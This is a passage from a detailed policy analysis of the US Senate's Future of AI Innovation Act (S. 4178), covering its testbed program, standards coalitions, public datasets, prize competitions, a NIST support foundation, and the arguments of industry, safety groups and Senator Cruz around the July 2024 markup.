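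Adding the Energy Department's name to the rule would have been much simpler than the available workarounds, none of which was very good. The company could leave its material unmarked so that the laboratories could see it, but it would then lose the exemption from public-records requests that the marking triggers, and have only the weaker, ordinary exemption for trade secrets. The laboratories could instead send their questions to the company and let it run the test, but this would fail if the questions were classified and the company had no staff or facilities cleared to handle them. The department could also lend its scientists to NIST, where they might count as NIST staff.

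S. 3952, the version of the bill reintroduced in February 2026, does not add it. The new bill replaces the safety institute with CAISI in section 101's access rule and leaves the rule in section 102 unchanged. It also gives the testbed program one new activity, a hackathon to look for security weaknesses in AI systems.

### The materials-science testbed

As introduced, Section 103 required the Commerce and Energy Departments to set up a testbed to "identify, test, and synthesize new materials" for advanced manufacturing, using AI, robotics and autonomous laboratories. In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses a material, machines make it and measure its properties, and the software uses the results to choose the next one.

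Under the reported text, the departments "may use" the section 102 program to advance materials science, but they no longer have to build a testbed. The section's heading still refers to one. On the day of the markup, the Senate Commerce Committee still announced that the bill would create testbed programs for new materials.

The committee widened the subject. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, proposed adding "energy storage and optimization" in an amendment that the U.S. Senate printed for the markup. Research on batteries would have qualified. The departments could also have drawn on Manufacturing USA, a network of research institutes, and the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which advises smaller manufacturers.

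The introduced text also had a section under which the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department would have worked together on using AI for scientific discovery. The reported text omits that section and uses its number, 104, for rules on coordination and payment.

### Paying the laboratories

Under the reimbursement rule in section 104, NIST would have paid the testbed program's other leader for the laboratories' work. This would have protected the laboratories, because free work for NIST could have displaced the research that Congress pays them to do. But NIST would have had no new money for these payments, so the rule might have discouraged the large tests where NIST most needed the laboratories' help.

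"The Secretary" could waive payment if this helped to carry out the Commerce Department's missions. Section 104 doesn't define the term. In section 102 it means the energy secretary, but the reference to Commerce's missions suggests that it means the commerce secretary here. If so, the Commerce Department could have excused itself and its partners from paying the Energy Department. The next subsection bars the commerce secretary from using the Energy Department's "monetary resources". Free computing time is not money, so the two provisions don't conflict, but the Energy Department would still have borne the cost.

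A later version of Luján's bill, the TEST AI Act of 2025, gives the Energy Department, which owns the equipment, more control over access than the earlier version did. The two departments would sign a memorandum of understanding and reassess it every two years, and the energy secretary would determine what access to Energy Department staff and facilities is necessary (U.S. Senate, 2025).

Section 104 of S. 4178 also directed the commerce secretary to avoid duplicating the work of the Energy Department's research bodies and of "relevant industries". Developers already test their own models, and an independent test deliberately repeats some of that work. The Future of Life Institute valued the program partly because an impartial tester would not have a company's conflict of interest. A developer could have cited the clause to oppose a test it disliked, although a sensible official would not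 treat an independent check as duplication.

### Evaluation and expiry

The progress report required by section 105 was due one year after enactment. In the reported text, this was also the deadline for starting the testbed program, so the report might have described a program that had barely begun. It had to include agreements, schedules, deliverables and the total amount of the reimbursable agreements, but not the results of the tests.

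The bill required NIST and the Energy Department to evaluate the program more fully within three years of its start. They had to assess how well it encouraged collaboration and how it affected the use of AI in government and business. Neither measure would have shown whether the tests were accurate, found any problems, or led companies to fix them.

The bill as introduced set no end date for the program, but the reported version would have ended it seven years after enactment. Even if the agencies had used all the time allowed, Congress would have received the evaluation about three years before the program expired. The safety institute had no expiry date.

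The expiry clause also ended "the requirements of this section", which, read literally, include the confidentiality rules. A company that shared secrets in the sixth year might have had to rely on ordinary trade-secret law to protect them in the eighth.

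## International coalitions, public data and prize competitions

The rest of S. 4178 dealt with AI standards abroad, regulatory obstacles at home, government data, prizes and a new nonprofit to support NIST. Cantwell and Young rewrote most of these provisions in July and made two requirements for federal agencies optional. The committee then added the nonprofit and a condition on China.

### A coalition on AI standards

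Companies do not have to test their products separately for each market if the markets share common standards. The choice of standard also matters commercially, because companies that already follow the one adopted have less to change than their competitors.

Section 111 of the April bill was mainly about shared standards. It required the commerce secretary, the secretary of state and the director of the White House science office to "jointly seek to form an alliance or coalition" with like-minded governments, whose members would coordinate on AI standards, promote common ones and cooperate on innovation. The three officials also had to develop what governments would need for the "coherent global application of artificial intelligence safety standards", including agreements to share information where appropriate. Under such an agreement, a government that found a dangerous flaw in a model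 could have warned other countries where people were using it.

The reported text omits the clause on safety standards. The coalitions it proposes would support "private sector-led development and adoption of standards" and encourage international standards organizations to adopt technical standards developed in the United States. The section's heading changed from "harmonization" of standards to "alignment", a looser goal. The safety institute had a separate duty to coordinate with its foreign counterparts, so some joint safety work might have continued there.

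Blackburn had said in April that the bill "strengthens our national posture in standard setting bodies". The rewritten section fits that description better than the April version did. Other committee members seem to have shared her interest, since the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) lists a separate Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act among the bills members approved on the day of the markup.

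The new emphasis could have made coalitions harder to form. Japan or Britain might gladly help write common standards, but would have less reason to join a group whose stated purpose included spreading American ones. But standards organizations generally work by consensus, so the United States couldn't have imposed its preferences through a coalition. Both texts also required officials only to "seek" a coalition.

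The leadership also changed. NIST's head and the energy secretary, who also ran the testbed program, would lead coordination among federal agencies, and NIST's head alone would seek the coalitions. NIST knows far more about technical standards than the State Department but has less experience negotiating with governments. The secretary of state kept a say in which countries could join.

On the day of the markup, the Senate Commerce Committee announced that the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the State Department would seek an alliance with "the most technologically advanced like-minded democracies". This was a poor summary of the substitute, which gave the foundation only a consulting role and did not require partners to be democracies.

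### Which countries could have joined

Both texts required "technology trust criteria" for partner countries. A partner had to be highly advanced in science and technology. The criteria also had to support the World Trade Organization's principles for developing international standards, such as transparency, openness and decisions by consensus. The April text also included a commitment to use open international standards, but the sponsors later dropped it.

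A partner also needed "sufficient" intellectual property protections, safety standards and approaches to managing risk, and it had to develop and coordinate export controls and measures to protect research. Neither text defines "sufficient". The reported text kept safety standards as an entry requirement, although it removed them from the coalition's work.

These conditions suit rich allies that already restrict exports of sensitive technology. Many other countries would have struggled to meet them, which seems to be why the sponsors added that nothing in the section would constrain "separate engagement with emerging economies" on AI.

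The reported section gives several of these decisions partly to "the Director" but does not define the title. The April version defined it as the director of the White House science office. The sponsors deleted that definition, but the title probably still meant the same official.

### The condition on China

The substitute does not mention China in this section. The reported text makes China ineligible for the coalitions until the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, determines that China is complying with the commitments it made on joining the World Trade Organization. The determination must appear in a report to Congress that a 2000 law already requires.

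The secretaries of commerce, energy and state, together with the undefined director, would then have to send Congress a joint report. It had to cover:

- why exchanging information with the Chinese government served US national security
- the risk that technology or intellectual property would reach China through the coalition and harm national security
- how the officials would address human rights concerns in any joint research
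- how well they could monitor China's commitments to the coalition

The determination would have triggered this report even if nobody wanted China to join, so officials who opposed cooperation would still have had to submit "a detailed justification" for it. Congress would not have had to approve China's entry.

The condition probably would have changed little in practice, because China would already have had to count as "like-minded" and meet the requirements on intellectual property and export controls. The added paragraph would mostly have kept later administrations from admitting China by interpreting those terms loosely. This limit was incomplete, because the Trade Representative works for the president.

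Compliance with trade commitments is also an odd test for cooperation on AI. China could have failed it over a dispute about farm products, regardless of its record on AI safety, or passed it while developing AI that the other members considered dangerous.

The paragraph would not have prevented other talks about AI between the American and Chinese governments. It also would not have kept American companies out of international standards bodies with Chinese members, since section 111 protected the right to take part in them. The paragraph named only China, while section 101's bar on foreign-controlled organizations also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. Only the general criteria would have kept those three governments out of a coalition.

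### The lost section on joint research

Section 112 of the April bill required the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, to support AI research with other countries. The projects had to match the foundation's priorities and have the potential to benefit American prosperity, security, health and well-being. The foundation was to build on existing programs, such as its National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes and Global Centers.

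Cantwell and Young deleted the section in July, moving the substance of one phrase, about sharing "data, expertise, and resources", into the aims of the section 111 coalitions. But a coalition of governments is a poor replacement for a research program. NIST's head would have had to find willing governments before collaboration could start, whereas the foundation could have begun with two universities.

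The deletion also narrowed the choice of partners. Under section 112, a participating country needed security measures and export controls to protect research, but it did not have to be like-minded or technologically advanced. Scientists in a poorer country with useful data on crops or disease might have qualified.

The duty disappeared, but the foundation could still have funded international projects under its existing powers, and section 112 offered it no new money. The Senate Commerce Committee had advertised the research plan in April but left it out of its July summary.

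### A study of regulatory barriers

Section 121 would have required the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report within a year on "regulatory impediments to innovation" in AI. The report would have had to include significant examples of federal laws and rules that directly affect AI innovation, including the ability of companies of all sizes to compete. It would also have had to evaluate the government's progress in using AI and recommend ways to increase the rate of innovation.

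The auditors would have had to consider binding rules and voluntary standards, possibly including guidance from the safety institute. Even a voluntary guideline can be expensive for a small company to follow if it is written for companies with large compliance staffs.

The section was titled "identification of risks and obstacles", but its text required a study of obstacles only. A rule that delays a medical AI product by six months would belong in the report as an impediment, but the auditors had no instruction to estimate how many patients the delay protected. They could still have discussed such benefits, and a good audit would have included them.

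The April version also required an assessment of the difficulties agencies face in enforcing the laws on the auditors' list, but the sponsors removed that requirement. The assessment would have helped Congress distinguish a bad rule from a reasonable one that an agency lacked the staff or expertise to apply to AI. Congress could have learned from the remaining study which rules companies found burdensome, but less about whether those rules worked.

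### Twenty public datasets

AI developers need data for training and testing, and federal agencies hold a lot of it, from weather records to farm surveys. Much of this data is hard to use until someone cleans, labels and documents it. Companies may not want to pay for that work if their competitors can use the result for free.

Section 201 required the White House science office to list priorities for federal investment in "curated, publicly available" government data and to pick 20 datasets. They had to be ones that private funders were unlikely to support adequately. The office had to invite public comment and weigh several considerations, including:

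- usefulness to sectors such as agriculture, health care and transportation, and to small businesses
- whether the data represented the entire US population
- opportunities to improve datasets that already existed
- national security risks from publishing the data

Another consideration was the government's October 2016 strategic plan for AI research. The clause did not mention later versions of the plan, although other items on the same list allowed for "any successor list".

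The April text required agencies on the government's AI coordinating committee to "award grants or otherwise establish incentives" to create or improve the chosen datasets, if Congress appropriated the money. The reported text only allowed the committee to "establish or leverage existing initiatives" to do so. The White House would still have had to choose 20 datasets, but nobody would have been required to create or improve them.

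The Senate Commerce Committee repeated in July that the bill, S. 4178, "directs federal science agencies to make curated datasets available". The requirement covered only datasets that an agency chose to create or improve, which it would have had to list in its public data inventory. Agencies could also have offered these datasets to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing power and data. The committee approved a separate bill on that resource, the CREATE AI Act, by a recorded vote of 19 to 7 at the same meeting where it approved S. 4178 by voice vote.

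The sponsors added a requirement for a report, due a year after enactment, on best practices and lessons learned in building such datasets. But neither version set a deadline for the list of 20, so the White House might have had few lessons to report by then.

#### Data for unfriendly countries

The introduced text and the substitute both said that agencies should ensure "data sharing is limited" with any country the commerce secretary found to be acting against US national security or foreign policy. The committee changed the wording to "no data sharing is permitted".

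This rule is hard to apply to public data, because anyone in China can download a file from an open American government website. If "sharing" includes publication, agencies could have published almost nothing under the program once the commerce secretary had named a single country. The drafters more likely meant direct transfers to a foreign government, such as access to unpublished records under a research agreement. The section separately allowed agencies to withhold information from public datasets, a more practical way to protect anything sensitive.

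### Grand challenges

A grand challenge is a difficult, clearly defined problem that a government sets for outside researchers, often with a prize for solving it. With a prize, unlike an ordinary grant, the government pays only for success. But competitors have to fund the work themselves, which favors those with money to spare.

| | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Three prizes, purchases or investments | None |
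| Agencies | All those on the AI coordinating committee | Commerce, Transportation and the National Science Foundation |
| Timetable | List of priorities within a year of enactment, three announcements within another year | Prize program optional, with a one-year deadline |
| Reports to Congress by the agencies | None | After each prize and every two years |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

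The April text required the president, acting through the White House science office, to ensure that agencies announced at least three initiatives. These could be prize competitions, "challenge-based acquisitions", in which the government buys solutions to a problem it has set, or "other research and development investments". The last category was so broad that agencies already funding AI research could perhaps have satisfied the requirement with three grants, as long as these matched the priorities and met conditions such as a benefit to American industry. The requirement would have been binding, but it was weaker than the committee's talk of grand challenge prizes suggested.

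Under the reported text, the White House "may establish a program to award prizes", and the three named agencies "may" run competitions if Congress provides the money. The section would have given them little new power because it relied on prize authority that agencies already had under the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, a law on moving federal research into commercial use. Agencies could have held AI competitions without S. 4178, and the five-year expiry date would not have ended that older authority.

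The bill would have required substantial preparation for pr

izes without requiring any agency to offer one. NIST, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the National AI Advisory Committee and the White House science office would each have had to select challenges. The White House office would also have had to publish a precise problem statement for each challenge, with targets and a method for checking entries.

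#### What the prizes could have been for

Both lists of possible subjects ranged from computer chips and manufacturing to ship navigation and the detection of fentanyl at the border. "Safety and controls" for AI was one of eight examples under the heading of long-term advances in computing. The sponsors added AI for science in July, and the U.S. Senate's reported print has three more subjects that are missing from the substitute:

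- explaining how AI systems work, including "mechanistic interpretability", the study of how the internal parts of a model produce its output
- protecting AI systems and algorithms from theft and attack
- using AI to modernize old software in government and critical infrastructure

The first of these partly restored a subject that the sponsors had cut from the safety institute's functions. Under the April bill, the institute would have had a continuing duty to research that subject, whereas a prize would be offered only if an agency chose the subject and found the money.

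The agencies also fit the subjects poorly. Blackburn had promoted the bill as a way to find AI tools that detect fentanyl, but the three agencies did not include the Department of Homeland Security, which guards the border. To hold a prize competition for such tools, the department would have had to use the older prize law.

#### Judging whether prizes work

The reported text required the Government Accountability Office to study federal prize competitions in general. The auditors had to ask whether anyone would have developed the winning technology without the prize, whether the prize sped up its development, and whether a grant or contract would have worked as well. These are the right questions, but they are difficult to answer because the auditors cannot observe what would have happened without the prize. A company that wins a prize for a better battery, for example, may have been about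 to build it anyway.

A second study, of the bill's own competitions, could have been due before the program started. The auditors had to report 180 days after enactment, but the White House had a year to start the program. The bill also directed the auditors to study competitions under "section 5108" of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, although it placed the program in section 5107. Both mistakes were already in the Senate's print of the substitute, and the committee did not correct them.

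### A foundation to support NIST

The Foundation for Standards and Metrology (the science of measurement), which the committee added in section 303, would have been a nonprofit corporation outside the government. Besides passing donations to NIST, it could have supported benchmark research, better laboratory facilities, efforts to turn federal research into products, and American participation in international standards work.

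The foundation could also have paid for travel, housing, health insurance and fellowships for "NIST associates", such as guest researchers, who work with NIST but are not its employees. This might have helped the safety institute bring in specialists for a year or two, although the section did not mention AI.

Eleven voting directors would govern the foundation. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, would appoint the first group after seeking a list of candidates from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The directors would have to come from a range of backgrounds, including universities, companies, investors and standards bodies. They would be unpaid and could not be Commerce Department employees. NIST's director would sit on the board without a vote.

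The board would have filled later vacancies itself, so the government would have lost control over appointments after the first directors' terms ended. NIST would still have had some influence, because the board would have had to coordinate its activities with the agency. The section gave half of the first directors four-year terms and the other half five-year terms, which is impossible with eleven directors.

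The section contained safeguards against the donor influence that worried the Future of Life Institute. The foundation could not accept money from certain foreign countries and organizations "of concern". It had to limit donors' ability to dictate how it used their gifts. Each year, it had to publish donors' names and any restrictions on their gifts. Directors and staff had to stay out of decisions that would directly or predictably affect their finances or those of a business in which they had an interest.

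An AI company could still have given money to the foundation while one of its employees sat on the board. The employee would have had to recuse themselves from a decision about a benchmark for the company's products, but could have helped set the foundation's general priorities. Publishing the gift would have let outsiders see the connection, but would not have prevented it.

One sentence made the foundation "the sole entity responsible" for its listed activities, some of which NIST does itself, such as working with universities and industry. Congress presumably did not intend to take these away from NIST, and the sentence probably meant only that no other organization would run the foundation's programs.

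NIST could have transferred $500,000 to $1.25 million a year to the foundation. That might have paid for a small office but not much research, and it would have left NIST with less money until donations made up the difference. The foundation would have had to submit a plan for supporting itself within five years, but the section set no date for the transfers to stop.

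## The case for the bill and the supporters who wanted more

The sponsors presented S. 4178 mainly as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI. When they introduced it, the Senate Commerce Committee warned that foreign adversaries and competitors were investing heavily in AI. It said the bill would build on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds chip factories and scientific research. Cantwell said the bill would ensure the country led on AI "for decades to come".

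The sponsors' statements are short, but their reasoning about the safety institute seems to have been roughly as follows. If companies and government experts agree on how to test AI systems, a hospital or a bank can compare products without relying on each seller's claims. Customers who trust the tests will probably buy sooner, which helps pay for further development. If other countries adopt the same tests, exporting also gets easier. Because industry would help write the standards and no company would have to follow them, the sponsors could say that the standards would not slow anyone down.

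Supporters also wanted the testing done by an institute with a stable legal basis. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that worked on catastrophic risks from AI, made this argument most plainly, pointing out that without a statute, the institute's scope could shift or even disappear "through simple department-level action".

### Cantwell, Young and Blackburn

Cantwell emphasized testing more as the bill advanced. In April she listed the institute alongside the national laboratories and the prizes. By the markup, the Senate Commerce Committee was quoting her on an institute "already developing voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced AI models" and on testbeds that would assess the most complex models. Young's July statement differed from his April one only in a reference to the day's vote, and Blackburn's had not changed.

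Young presented AI as a race that the United States should win with its democratic values intact. His April press statements didn't name the institute, but in January 2024 he had led a letter asking the Senate Appropriations Committee for $10 million to establish it. Cantwell, Rounds and Heinrich also signed. The letter, printed in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young Leads Effort to Ensure U.S. Leadership in AI Innovation* (2024), described the institute as "a pivotal and cost-effective strategy" for keeping American leadership and mentioned public education as a way to help "demystify" AI. The institute's absence from his April statements is therefore weak evidence that he cared mainly about the rest of the bill.

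Blackburn is a better example of a sponsor with other priorities. She wanted to make sure that "the government helps, rather than hinders, technological advancement". In the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), her staff did tell Tennesseans that the bill authorized the institute, but they used the committee's wording rather than hers. The bill was easier to get through committee because three senators could support it for such different reasons, but those differences also meant that they might not all fight for the same parts of it later.

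### The letter of 29 July 2024

Two days before the markup, 49 companies, universities and other organizations wrote to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee. The Senate leaders were Cantwell and Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, organized the letter with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. ARI's co-founder lists the signers in Gastfriend (2024), *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*.

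The list of signatories was unusually mixed. It included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, which develop large models; Salesforce, IBM and Palantir, which sell software to other businesses; and the National Retail Federation, which represents retailers. The Center for AI Policy, the Future of Life Institute, the Free Software Foundation and EleutherAI, which releases open models, also signed. Google and Anthropic were not on the list. Anthropic agreed a month later to let the institute test its models, so its absence does not suggest that it opposed the bill.

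The signers asked Congress to authorize the institute within NIST, mostly for business reasons. They cited a December 2023 survey in which 52% of small businesses named issues such as data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI, and 50% named uncertainty over regulation. They argued that companies outside the technology industry often can't afford to develop their own tests, which the institute could supply. NIST's voluntary Privacy Framework had already helped some firms win customers' trust. They said a statutory institute would also ensure that companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice" in writing the guidelines.

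The letter's signers warned that without the institute, the United States risked losing its lead to "allies and adversaries alike" that were developing their own tests and standards. The letter doesn't mention catastrophic risks, although several of the signers work mainly on them. A coalition that included both the National Retail Federation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund could probably agree on little beyond the value of good tests.

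The Senate Commerce Committee announced that the signers were urging Congress to pass the Cantwell–Young bill, and Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had endorsed it. But the letter doesn't name any bill. The signers asked for "appropriate authorization" and didn't mention prizes, datasets or a coalition with allies. The organizers wrote again in October, after the House Science Committee had approved its own bill. ITI and ARI (2024) named both bills and asked the two chambers to agree on a final text, without saying which they preferred. They also asked Congress to "provide the resources" for the institute, and for testing before companies deploy their models.

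Some organizations endorsed S. 4178 by name. The Center for Data Innovation's *Letter in Support of “The Future of AI Innovation Act”* (2024) went to the four sponsors a week after they introduced the bill, and OpenAI announced its endorsement at the end of July. Axios recalled in 2026 that the bill had enjoyed "broad industry support". That is a fair description of support for the institute, but there is less evidence that industry cared about the rest of the bill.

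### Why AI companies would support a body that tests their models

Supporting the institute required very little of a developer. A company could refuse a test or ignore the result, and still keep its secrets. In return, a government test might reassure its customers, and it might get help with dangers it couldn't easily assess alone. OpenAI (2024) wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were "best managed by the federal government", whose agencies had the necessary expertise. In a post quoted by IT Brief New Zealand, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the company had "consistently supported the mission of the institute".

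International companies also stood to gain from the institute's work with its foreign counterparts. In comments to NIST on Biden's executive order, Microsoft asked the agency to keep encouraging "convergence and alignment on practices" among industry, civil society, the US government and international partners.

State legislation gave the companies another reason to support S. 4178. In the summer of 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety and security protocols, with enforcement by the state's attorney general. OpenAI's remarks about federal expertise come from its letter of 21 August opposing SB 1047. In that letter, OpenAI cited its endorsement of S. 4178 as evidence that Congress was already acting, and described S. 4178 as one of several bills "to regulate frontier AI models". That description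 is wrong, because S. 4178 placed no requirements on developers.

Other opponents of SB 1047 cited the institute in the same way. Two trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), pointed to leading companies' work with it when they asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto the bill, which he did in September. When OpenAI signed its testing agreement with the institute in August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level". TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* interpreted this as an indirect criticism of SB 1047, which, unlike the agreement, carried penalties for violations.

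S. 4178 would not have overridden any state law, so it was useful to these companies as an argument. In March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also proposed that the federal government preempt state AI laws and offer companies a voluntary framework, perhaps under a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute.

The companies may have sincerely wanted a single set of national rules, even if it was convenient for them that those rules didn't exist yet. Smith (2023), Microsoft's president, had told a Senate subcommittee that a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley was "a strong and positive step towards effectively regulating AI". OpenAI also said it supported federal regulation.

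A different suspicion is that large companies hoped to burden small ones. McKay, in *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*, suggested that OpenAI might be trying to build public trust and head off stricter laws, and that its involvement could produce rules favoring established companies. OpenAI and Anthropic still faced this criticism two years later, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The criticism is weaker against S. 4178 than against a licensing law, because a small developer could have skipped the tests. The risk would have come later, if big customers had started requiring developers to follow guidelines that the largest developers had helped write. The smaller companies and open-source groups that signed the July letter apparently thought they were better off taking part.

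### What the safety groups wanted

The Center for AI Policy responded on the day the senators introduced the bill. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, was "thrilled" by the testbeds for biological, cyber and nuclear threats and welcomed the alliances on standards. But the *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024) objected that the bill relied entirely on voluntary standards. Green-Lowe argued that if companies are free to disregard best practices, some "will be tempted to cut corners" to reach the market first.

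By the end of July, the Center for AI Policy was much more positive. Its *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024) called the committee's votes "a crucial milestone" and did not repeat the objection. The changes to the bill don't explain the shift in tone, since it was still voluntary and the sponsors had removed much of its language about harm.

The center praised S. 4178 as part of a package of four bills, which probably explains its support. One of the others, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, would have required companies deploying "critical-impact" AI to carry out detailed risk assessments. Someone who wanted binding rules could accept a voluntary testing institute as one part of that package. The weakness of this position is that Congress votes on bills separately and could have passed S. 4178 alone. Green-Lowe called the committee's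 approval "just the beginning".

In November, the Future of Life Institute, which had also signed the July letter, compared S. 4178 with the House's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, H.R. 9497. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, led that bill, and the House Science Committee approved it on 11 September 2024.

### The House bill and the Senate bill compared

| | H.R. 9497 (House) | S. 4178 (Senate) |
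|---|---|---|
| Name of the body | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute |
| Authorized funding | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 | None |
| Testbed program | None | Run with the Energy Department |
| Guidance on synthetic content and on protecting AI systems from attack | None | Included |
| Support for federal agencies in reducing AI risks | Included | None |
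| Reports to Congress | On the whole center, with its budget and goals | On the testbeds and the consortium |
| Special expert hires at NIST | Up to 15, until 2029 | Up to 30, until 2035 |
| Expiry | Six years after enactment | None for the institute, seven years for the testbeds |
| Use of a company's information to regulate it | Prohibited | Not prohibited |

The Senate bill, S. 4178, provided for much more testing than the House bill, H.R. 9497. The Future of Life Institute considered the Senate bill's testbed program important, and the House bill had nothing like it. The institute also wanted government research on deepfakes, which it linked to fraud and election manipulation, and only the Senate bill provided for that.

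The House bill was better on oversight. Starting in 2026, it would have required NIST to send two named committees a summary of the center's budget, along with the goals and measures the center used to judge its work. S. 4178 had no such requirement for the institute. Under the House bill, the center would also have helped federal agencies reduce AI risks, and NIST would have had to assess how AI could create economic or national security risks. The Future of Life Institute called the lack of help for agencies a "crucial gap" in the Senate bill.

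The institute also preferred the House bill's approach to China, which left room for cautious cooperation, while the Senate committee had added a condition that kept China out of the standards coalition. The institute thought contact with strategic competitors could be especially valuable for safety, and wanted the head of the new body to decide when technical talks with China were safe. It pointed out that American companies were the main publishers of open models in 2024, so China was already getting information from the United States without giving much back. This argument is weaker now that the best open models are Chinese. The institute also wanted the Senate's study of regulatory barriers to look for places where regulation was insufficient.

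The House bill's $10 million was its most obvious advantage, but a modest one. The Future of Life Institute thought the sum would give the center some security in its first year but was too small for the job. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) did not estimate how or when NIST would spend the money. The summary notes that H.R. 9497 would have extended NIST's special hiring authority by two years, from 2027 to 2029.

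Neither bill let the new body compel companies to act. A bill combining the Senate's testbeds with the House's funding and reports would have addressed many of the Future of Life Institute's objections, but not its doubts about voluntary cooperation.

### Could a voluntary institute without a budget have achieved much?

The sponsors had a reasonable answer on money, since Young and his colleagues had asked the appropriators for it separately. In March 2024 they welcomed $10 million for the institute in that year's spending bill, the same amount the House bill proposed to authorize for the following year. The money would pay for experts in red-teaming and capability evaluation, a joint research center and support for the consortium, according to *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024). In April, more than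 80 organizations asked Congress to fund NIST's next request for AI work in full (Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

Still, $10 million is a small budget for AI work. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) put leading private-sector researchers' pay at close to $1 million a year. The whole sum would have covered about ten such salaries, with nothing left for computing. Congress also had to appropriate the money again each year, and S. 4178 specified no amount to support the request.

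The institute's lack of power to compel testing is harder to defend. The sponsors' best reply was that a government can't sensibly require a test until it knows which tests work. Meta made this point against SB 1047 in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The letter said there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the California bill called for. Meta had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, someone had to develop the benchmarks, and the bill gave that job to the institute. Once good tests existed, Congress or a regulator could make them mandatory.

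There is also a case for keeping enforcement power away from NIST in particular. The signers of the July letter valued NIST partly because it doesn't regulate, and companies may share more with scientists who can't fine them. McBride (2024) warned that recent AI proposals in Congress and the executive branch risked entangling the agency (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST's Integrity*). But this supports giving that power to another agency, which S. 4178 didn't do either.

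Voluntary testing had a mixed record even in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had promised in 2023 to give Britain's AI safety institute access to their models. By June 2024, Haven reported, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so. OpenAI had shared models after release, but it was unclear whether the company had allowed any testing beforehand. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had called testing before deployment "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". The American agreements of August 2024 were not public, and the announcement did not define a serious finding or specify what would happen if a company ignored one. Haven still considered the agreements a foundation to build on.

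The leading companies have kept taking part. In September 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for its cyber capabilities. The Trump administration reviewed Astra under a voluntary framework that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before release. "But we of course did it", Altman told Axios. So the prediction that strong developers would refuse has not held up well. However, the White House doesn't plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the reviews are or whether they change a release.

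Green-Lowe's objection was about a different kind of company, one that is behind its rivals and could catch up by skipping the tests. A careful developer that waits a month for results gives such a company a month to catch up. S. 4178 offered the careful developer nothing to make up for the delay, except the hope that customers would prefer a model the government had tested.

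## The case against the bill and the July 2024 markup

The safety groups worried that S. 4178 would do too little, while Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, thought it would do too much. At the markup on 31 July 2024, the committee rejected most of the amendments on which Cruz is known to have sought a vote, but it adopted at least one of them and several other additions. It then approved the bill by voice vote.

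### Cruz's argument

The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Cruz predicted at the markup that Donald Trump would rescind it if he won in November, according to *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), a summary of the meeting by the law firm DLA Piper. Supporters wanted a statute because it would protect the institute from a new administration, which gave Cruz a reason to oppose one.

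Cruz also objected to NIST's role, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. He complained that Biden's order had NIST guiding agencies and companies in "developing standards by which to regulate AI". He said the bill takes the authority Biden gave NIST and "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute". He also criticized NIST's risk framework for generative AI for citing "extraordinary" risks that included misinformation, environmental impacts and the worsening of "historical, societal and systemic biases".

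His worry about regulation applies even if the institute has no power to regulate. For example, if the institute published a voluntary guideline on testing AI systems that decide who gets a loan, a banking regulator could later expect every bank to follow it, even though Congress had never voted to require it.

The committee's agenda gave this worry some support. On the same day, members approved the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, under which NIST would recommend to other agencies "technical, risk-based guardrails" for high-impact AI systems, according to Transformer. NIST would therefore have been advising regulators while also writing voluntary guidance under the Future of AI Innovation Act.

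Cruz also objected to the people he expected to shape the standards, saying that "White House political officials and members of big tech" would run the institute. In his account, wealthy AI entrepreneurs and their allies "hype up AI inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous" and then ask the government to save them from themselves. Heilweil of FedScoop quoted him calling the companies' claims an "absurd exaggeration that would make Arthur C. Clarke and Isaac Asimov laugh". He believed the companies were pushing for legislation that would favor them and stifle innovation.

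Others in his party shared the suspicion. Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024) reported that, the day before the markup, an unnamed senior Republican aide said there was evidence that large technology companies had captured the Biden administration's AI policy. The aide pointed to officials who had worked in the industry.

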